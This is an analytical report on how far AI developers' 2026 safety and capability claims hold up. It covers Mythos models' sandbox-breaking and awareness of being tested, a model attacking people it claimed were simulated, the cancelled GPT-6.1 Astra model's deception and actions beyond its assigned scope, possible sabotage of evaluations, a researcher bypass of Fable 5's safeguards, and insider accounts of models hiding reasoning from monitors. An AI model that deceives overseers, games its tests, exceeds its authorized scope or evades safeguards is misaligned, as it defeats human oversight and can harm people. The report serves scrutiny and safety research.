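Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 are open to the same doubt. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), the model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. But it conceded that the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Between the July incident and the release of Mythos 5.2, the company had already written about how difficult it is to build tests that predict real-world behavior.

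### Why good results lose more of their value than bad ones

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly failing 1% of the safe ones. If no model can recognize the test, 10 dangerous models pass along with 891 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models instead recognize the test and behave well four times out of five, 82 of them pass, and a model that passes has over an 8% chance of being dangerous. The chance was 10% before the test, so passing is almost no evidence that a model is safe.

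A failed test also becomes weaker evidence, but to a much smaller degree. In the first case, 90 dangerous models and 9 safe ones fail, so 91% of the models that fail are dangerous. In the second, 18 dangerous models and 9 safe ones fail, so the share is 67%, still far above the initial 10%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever models that recognize a test tend to hide bad behavior and safe models rarely fail.

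Some models may do the opposite and behave worse because they think that nothing in the test is real. A developer could then dismiss an alarming result as play-acting. After the July incident, AISI's researchers investigated this by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation and running Mythos 5 in it repeatedly (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

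Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The original incident supports this, since the model's target was a real person. However, some alarming test results may not predict the same behavior in use, because a contrived enough scenario might provoke behavior that would never occur outside it.

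A misaligned model that helps to build its own tests could also, in principle, sabotage them. According to IAPS, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the systems used to evaluate them. IAPS presents sabotage as a risk and does not claim that it happened.

### Do developers act on bad results?

Whether test results hold up matters less if a developer ignores or hides the bad ones. The best recent evidence of a developer acting on bad results comes from OpenAI, which confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task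 without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it reported what it had done.

OpenAI gave up a model that it had expected to power ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A company that only wanted tests for show would probably have released it. Evaluation awareness also gives little reason to doubt the results, because they showed the model behaving badly.

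Still, the cancellation was a limited loss for OpenAI. Its customers already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier the same month, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Outsiders cannot retest a model that was never released, and they don't know how many other models developers released despite poor results.

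*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The Astra decision supports the claim that it slows down, but one cancelled launch is not enough to dismiss Robinson's criticism, because he was unusually well placed to see how test results became published claims. A broken culture would be more likely to affect choices that readers rarely see, such as how long to keep testing after a good result, and does not mean that any particular number in a system card is wrong.

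## What happened when outsiders checked the claims about Claude Mythos Preview?

Outsiders could check more about Claude Mythos Preview than about most withheld models, because Anthropic's claims concerned flaws in other people's software, which its maintainers could verify. Hired security firms and maintainers have since confirmed that the model found large numbers of serious flaws, though it overrated many of them. Outsiders have done the least checking on the most alarming claims, which are about turning flaws into attacks.

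### The claims of April 7, 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a program that gave access only to selected organizations. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It added that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

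Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read and run the code. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and interesting. The paper describes several of them in detail. One, 27 years old, let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 17 years old, let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers running FreeBSD, a related system.

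They also tested whether the model could write exploits, which are attacks that use a software flaw. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, including the sandbox that confines an attacker who gets in, so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

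The evidence for "thousands" was weaker. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead reported that its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings held up as well, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

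### How a hash commitment works

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to verify claims about flaws they could not see, so they published *hash commitments* for some of the flaws. A hash commitment works in four steps.

1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw, or the code of an exploit, and keeps the file private.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string, in this case 56 characters long. This string, the hash, serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
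3. Anthropic publishes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to the file, so attackers learn nothing about the flaw.
4. After the flaw is fixed, or once a deadline passes, Anthropic publishes the file. Anyone can run it through SHA-3 and compare the result with the published hash.

If the file's hash matches the one Anthropic published, the file existed by the day the hash appeared. Anthropic could not have written a different file later and passed it off as the original, because there are about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ possible hashes and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same one. To confirm the date, an outsider needs an independent copy of the page from that day, since Anthropic can edit its own website.

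A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real. As Carlini and colleagues noted, the hidden files could even be empty. The number of hashes also does not show how many flaws there are, since a company could publish a thousand hashes of worthless files, or several for one flaw. The April post listed 15 hashes for about a dozen findings, some of which had one hash for the report and another for the exploit. Even if every file turned out to be sound, they would account for only about a dozen of the thousands of flaws claimed. The hashes still put some pressure on Anthropic, because anyone can see which of the files it has failed to publish.

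### Which commitments has Anthropic opened?

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software. In mid-July, Anthropic's post still showed all 15 hashes and no links. It was too early to call the promise broken, because the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was August 20.

Some of the flaws may have become public in another way. The post described a flaw in unnamed virtual-machine software, which keeps cloud customers' programs apart. The flaw let a program inside one virtual machine write to the host's memory. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, later thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw that fits this description in its virtual-machine software, Firecracker. That flaw affected only users who had turned on an optional feature. The resemblance is weaker evidence than a matching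 hash, which would confirm that this was the flaw Anthropic described in April.

In May, Anthropic started a much larger public ledger of commitments, covering findings it has reported or plans to report. By November 2, the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). When the disclosure period for a finding ends, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how readers can then download the underlying file and check its hash. The November dashboard also linked its findings to more than 90 public entries in CVE, the standard catalog of known software flaws, which outsiders can look up without relying on Anthropic.

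The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure only that a file existed by the time its hash appeared in public. That may have been much later than the listed date, because Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice in its first few months, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and has followed the project since it began.

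Garrity's first check, in June, found other gaps. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the only one from the launch for which he could find a public CVE number. It also reported that ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day limit but still undisclosed. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so the delays may have been within its rules. By November the FreeBSD flaw was on the dashboard.

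### The missing false-positive rate

Critics of the April announcement included Heidy Khlaaf, a safety researcher at the AI Now Institute, and Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security. The main objection was that Anthropic had not given a false-positive rate, the share of the model's reports that are wrong. A count of reported flaws means little without this rate, since a tool that flagged every line of code would find every flaw. Agreement on severity does not show how often the model was wrong, because Anthropic did not state how many reports its contractors had rejected as false.

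Anthropic could partly guard against false reports of memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. A tool called Address Sanitizer catches these errors as the program runs, so false positives are unlikely. Carlini and colleagues had not yet found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and all 112 bugs that Anthropic had found with the older Opus 4.6 and reported to Firefox proved real. They conceded that they had no such check for logic errors, where the code runs without crashing but allows something its designers meant to forbid, such as logging in without a password.

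Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of thousands of findings from 198 reviews. If the 198 reports were a random sample, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 85% and 93%. But Anthropic sent the highest-severity findings to human reviewers first, which is a bigger problem than the sample's size because reviewers may have agreed less often about the rest.

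### From 1,752 checks to 3,900 flaws

Anthropic supplied the missing rate six weeks later. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had then tried to reproduce some of the findings. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Findings | Number | Share of those checked |
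|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 100% |
| Valid | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Of the 1,752 reports checked, about 9% were false and another 28% described real flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them. The other 1,094 (62%) were confirmed as high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic applied that 62% rate to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that they included "nearly 3,900" such flaws (1,094 ÷ 1,752 × 6,202 ≈ 3,873).

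The estimate of 3,900 assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the 1,752 checked ones. If the checked findings were a random sample, chance would shift the total by only about 140 either way. But Anthropic did not describe them as random, and if reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the rate would be lower among the rest. If the unchecked findings held up at half the rate of the checked ones, the total would be about 2,480, and if only one in five held up, it would be about 2,000. A heavily biased sample could therefore make 3,900 much too high and still leave a total in the thousands.

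The estimate leaves out almost all the candidates the model rated medium or low severity, which made up most of the 23,019. A copy of the dashboard from the same day (Anthropic, 2026) shows the firms had reviewed only 1,900 candidates of any severity. The estimate also excludes the more than ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners reported finding in important software. Anthropic published no comparable breakdown for those flaws.

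"Valid" is also a generous category. Anthropic counts a real finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, perhaps because the affected code is hard to reach. Anthropic also hired the firms that made these judgments. But the firms had professional reputations to protect, and they rejected or downgraded more than a third of the findings they reviewed, so they were not simply approving their client's work.

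According to Anthropic, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. Those findings include some from other Claude models, so 94.2% isn't the rate for Mythos Preview alone.

### Severity

The May figures are hard to reconcile with the 89% agreement reported in April. If reviewers agreed with nearly all of the model's severity ratings, they should have upheld far more than 62% of its high and critical ones.

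The November dashboard suggests an explanation. It compares the model's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings and reports exact agreement on 88.0%, almost the same as in April. Of these findings, the firms confirmed 96% of those Claude had rated high or critical. But the comparison includes only findings on the ledger, meaning those Anthropic had reported to maintainers or planned to report. Most reports the firms rejected had dropped out by then, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious of the rest. The 198 reports in April may have gone through a similar filter. Anthropic has not described how it chose them, so this is a guess, but it would allow all three figures to be correct.

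Maintainers rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. About five months into the project, Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. According to Anthropic, maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see when it assigns a rating. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that a count of serious findings based on Claude's own ratings will be too high.

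Garrity also found more withdrawn or duplicate entries on the ledger (247) than fixed flaws (202), which made him question the true-positive rate Anthropic was reporting at the time, 91.4%. Two of Anthropic's practices help reconcile these figures. It withdraws an entry even when it only edits the details, because the edit changes the hash, and it counts a real flaw as a true positive even if someone else found it first. In November, however, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings.

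### curl and Firefox

The least flattering check came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. According to Garrity's summary of his account, three of the five Mythos findings he wrote about were false positives, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability.

Five reports are too few to give a reliable rate, but chance is an unlikely explanation for so many false ones. If each report had a 90.6% chance of being valid, three or more of the five would be false less than 1% of the time. More likely, the rate varies between projects. It may be lower where earlier reviewers have already found the easy flaws, or where nobody filters the reports before the maintainer sees them. A maintainer who receives unfiltered reports from the model should not expect nine in ten to be valid.

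Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. A fix is better evidence than a favorable opinion because the developer has to do work to make it. But the number doesn't show how many false reports Mozilla's engineers had to discard, or how serious the 271 vulnerabilities were. It also measures something different from the 181 exploits in Anthropic's April test, which used flaws that Anthropic already knew about.

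### Tests of attacking skill

The UK's AISI tested the model directly, in two rounds. In the first, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

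AISI also used *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practicing longer attacks. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from surveying a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so a better-funded attacker might get further. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

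The second round used a newer version of the model. AISI reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, since no model had solved it before.

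No one was defending either range. The simulated networks were small, the model started with access to them, and it faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. When Anthropic cited the second result in May, it wrote that the model was the first to solve both ranges and left out these limits.

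The two versions of Mythos Preview also caused much confusion. Some commentators had argued that the model was not notably better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that they were partly right, because some early benchmark results came from an internal version with cyber ability very close to GPT-5.5's. The April version, which Glasswing's participants received, was much stronger, so people who disagreed about "Mythos Preview" could each be right about a different version.

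The FreeBSD flaw led to a separate argument about whether other models could match Mythos Preview. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), first questioned who or what had discovered the flaw, then revised its account after Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic confirmed that he had found it using Mythos Preview. The post still argued that other models could do the same work, citing a reproduction by AISLE, a security company, and an exploit that another firm had written with Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that exploit in April, adding that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. Both examples weaken the idea that only Mythos Preview could exploit such a flaw. They are less informative about discovery, because anyone reproducing a published flaw already knows that there is something to find.

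### Claim by claim

Outside evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity flaws, at least if the unchecked findings are not far worse than the checked ones. Public records also support it. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, and found that the June total was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the announcement. Some of that rise probably reflects greater interest in looking for bugs, and OpenAI had started a similar effort, so the rise cannot all be attributed to Mythos Preview. On April 7, however, Anthropic's published evidence was too weak to justify the confidence of its headline.

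The public can only partly check the claim about flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Public records now show flaws in Linux and FreeBSD, and Mozilla's fixes cover Firefox. Anthropic's dashboard covers only open-source software, which leaves out Windows and most of Apple's products. Microsoft and Apple can check the claim privately for those products, but the public has to take it on trust.

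According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model's ability to write exploits, which turn flaws into complete attacks, concerned Anthropic most in internal testing and was a primary reason for restricting the model. The thousands of validated findings do not test this ability, since a flaw can be real without anyone being able to use it. AISI's ranges do test it, but only on undefended networks. Mythos Preview also came first on two new academic benchmarks of exploit writing, though Anthropic had supported the development of both. The most dramatic examples in April were attacks that escaped a web browser's defenses and took control of the computer. The two browser exploits covered by Anthropic's commitments still had not been disclosed in mid-July. Outsiders have good reason to believe that the model could write serious exploits, but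 not enough evidence to confirm how well those exploits work against a defended target.

The comparison with *all but the most skilled humans* is the least tested of the four. AISI's 20 hours was an estimate of how long a person would need, not the result of a contest between people and the model. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's view is useful because its own code was at stake, but it covers only one organization and one part of the job. A proper test would give skilled people and the model the same amount of time with the same unfamiliar software, then have someone else count the flaws each found.

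## How do AI companies restrict their strongest models, and does it reduce harm?

Anthropic restricts its strongest models by vetting users, limiting what they may do and storing what they type. The public gets the same model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI also vets the users of its cybersecurity models. These restrictions gave defenders a short head start over attackers, but the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software could not fix flaws fast enough to make full use of it.

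### From a chosen list to open applications

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. They could use it to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

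Tech Jacks Solutions objected that Anthropic had not published its membership criteria, so nobody could judge whether the choice was fair, and that other security teams had no published way to join. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries and gave a rough criterion, saying that for most members, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, far more than a company can pick by hand.

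In October, Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access under its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members to the highest (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The current terms cover Mythos 5.2 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
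| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users allowed | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

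Individuals prove their identity with a passport or similar document, and organizations give their business registration number. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show a credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for a published flaw. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. All three levels forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference.

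Anthropic asks applicants for evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public registry, but it accepts an organization's own attestation about internal security, including background checks on staff. It relies on applicants' word for this, much as the public relies on Anthropic's. Anthropic enforces some rules through software. For example, if an organization exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, everyone in the organization loses access until the number of users comes down.

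Vetting is better at establishing who somebody is than at predicting what they will do, so Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests. An attacker might, for instance, split a job into pieces that each look harmless. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible security customers who already have an agreement that nothing is stored can keep it for now. Anthropic still filters these customers' requests as they arrive, but it has no stored records to search afterwards. It plans to replace this exception with a system that monitors data held in the customer's own cloud.

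Access restrictions can also fail without an attack. A misapplied setting turned off the biology filter for Anthropic's outside contractors, an error that vetting would not have prevented.

OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. On April 30 it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders (AppSec Santa, 2026). OpenAI had earlier mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa. In May OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Some banks without Mythos could use the OpenAI model instead, according to CX Today. Competition between gated programs therefore helps defenders whom one company leaves out, but it also means an attacker needs to fool only the less careful company.

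### The public version

Fable 5, launched on June 9, was the first public model of the Mythos class. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model produces. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic argues that a distilled copy might circulate without safeguards. That is a fair concern, but the filter also protects Anthropic's business.

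Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because classifiers make mistakes. It calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter should find only answers of little use to an attacker, and would have to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology and chemistry, it diverted most requests because it was no longer certain that blocking a short list of weapons topics was enough.

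Anthropic estimated that the filters would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. The burden is very uneven, since a virologist may trigger the filters all day while a novelist never does. The company told Fortune (2026) that it expected to block some benign requests at first and wanted to make the model available as soon as it safely could.

Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid search for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. They found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said at launch that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

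### The June 2026 recall

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Claude, so the researchers worked for a company with a commercial interest in the model's success.

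On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut down both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

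The shutdown also cut off the defenders using Mythos 5, although the researchers had bypassed the public version's safeguards. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so Glasswing's members could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described as comparable in most cases.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the weakness narrow and the flaws minor, and argued that if the government applied the same standard for recalls to every company, none could release frontier models. Anthropic had said at launch that some bypasses were inevitable, so it had reason to complain about being surprised.

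The government's reasoning is much harder to assess, because most of what is public comes from Anthropic. The directive cited national security, but the letter gave no specific concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Officials may have had information they could not share, or may have wanted time to find out whether a small flaw led to a larger one. Outsiders had almost no evidence to judge whether the recall was justified.

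On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, June 27, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fuller defense. It reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration. (Anthropic's statement of June 12 had not mentioned the exploit code.) This comparison is good evidence that the Amazon researchers obtained nothing dangerous, and anyone with their report could repeat it. But the same method might have worked on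 more dangerous requests, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but does not describe trying it on harder tasks.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, published while the company was trying to restore confidence in its product. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the case for a recall looks weak.

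The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft one. Their proposal scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first criterion. A shared scale would give the two sides a specific score to argue about, but someone independent would still have to assign it.

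### How much did defenders fix?

The argument for gating a model that finds software flaws is that defenders can fix the flaws before attackers get a comparable model. The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders patch and how long their lead lasts. Anthropic's public figures cover only open-source software. The May figures below were reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

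| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share doubled, the backlog tripled, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between the two dates and maintainers patched about three. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic and its contractors had also confirmed many other flaws that they did not yet have the capacity to report.

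The true patch rate could be somewhat higher than 12%. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request, and some of these may be false alarms that maintainers have no reason to patch. The rate for the other 1,862 reports would be at most 34%, if every patch had gone to one of them. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can study a public patch to learn what the flaw was.

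At first, maintainers fixed serious flaws at a slightly higher rate. By May 22, they had fixed 75 of the 530 that Anthropic rated high or critical, or 14%. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, and expected many more patches soon. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The November figures support his complaint about patching more than Anthropic's prediction.

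Companies fixing their own software moved faster. Mozilla made 271 fixes to Firefox, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches. Within a month, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, though Anthropic gave no total for fixes. Unlike many open-source projects, these partners have paid engineers and control their own code.

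Access to the strongest model may matter less than having people to fix vulnerabilities. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That was more than 20 times the number of open-source patches in Anthropic's May count, although the flaws may have been easier or less serious. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

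### How long did the lead last?

How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted depends on which rival counts. AISI found GPT-5.5 roughly comparable to Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks, and OpenAI had a specialized cybersecurity version by May. By that measure, the lead lasted less than two months. Open-source maintainers had by then fixed about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. However, Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much stronger than GPT-5.5, which suggests a longer lead.

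A rival model is less of a threat if access to it is gated. Defenders lose their most important lead when attackers can get a Mythos-class model without vetting or effective safeguards. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Six months had passed by December. If open-source maintainers had kept patching three vulnerabilities a day, they would need about four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more.

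Anthropic itself shortened the period of strict gating. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 to the public, relying on safeguards to make this safe. A week before that release, it had said that it had not yet built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. Its ordinary models have also caught up with its gated ones. Opus 5.5, which was on general sale by early October, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off on a test of rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, a gated model from the end of August. Most of the protection now comes from filters on models that anyone can use, so a serious bypass of those filters would matter more than it would have in April.

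Nobody can count the attacks that gating prevented. Anthropic gives one concrete example of harm avoided, in which a partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But that benefit came from using the model, and the bank might have had it under open release too. The best argument for gating is that immediate open release would have given attackers the same tool on the same day, when almost none of these flaws had a patch. Even a short delay helps in that situation. It probably helped large companies with staff to spare the most, and volunteer projects whose code those companies also use the least.

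### Who gets left outside

A company that restricts access to a model decides which defenders get help first. Three of Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Claude through their cloud services. This gave Anthropic more reason to favor them than a neutral body would have had, though a neutral body might well have chosen them too because they run so much of the internet. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organization might eventually be the right one to run this kind of work.

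The October rules are fairer to small defenders because individuals can now apply and the criteria are public. A writer at AppSec Santa had already found the older version of the program quick, having been blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon. Individuals still cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, so an independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that flaws are real has to join or form an organization. The same rule affects people who want to check Anthropic's claims about exploit writing. They would need credentials in offensive security as well as in AI research, and Anthropic could narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion if it saw a violation of its policies.

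Biologists waited longer than security teams for access. At launch, Fable 5 sent most of their questions to the weaker model, and the planned program for vetted researchers was to start with a small number of people. Biologists can now apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Behind the gate

None of these controls covers the developer's own use of its models. The government's directive in June did bar Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, but it restricted them by nationality, regardless of how carefully they worked.

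Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared executives would choose profit over safety. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

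Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, but they are anonymous and gave no test results that others could examine. Their account is strong evidence that many staff are worried, and weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are. It fits the public record, since unreleased OpenAI models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident harmed an outside company even though the public had no access to the models.

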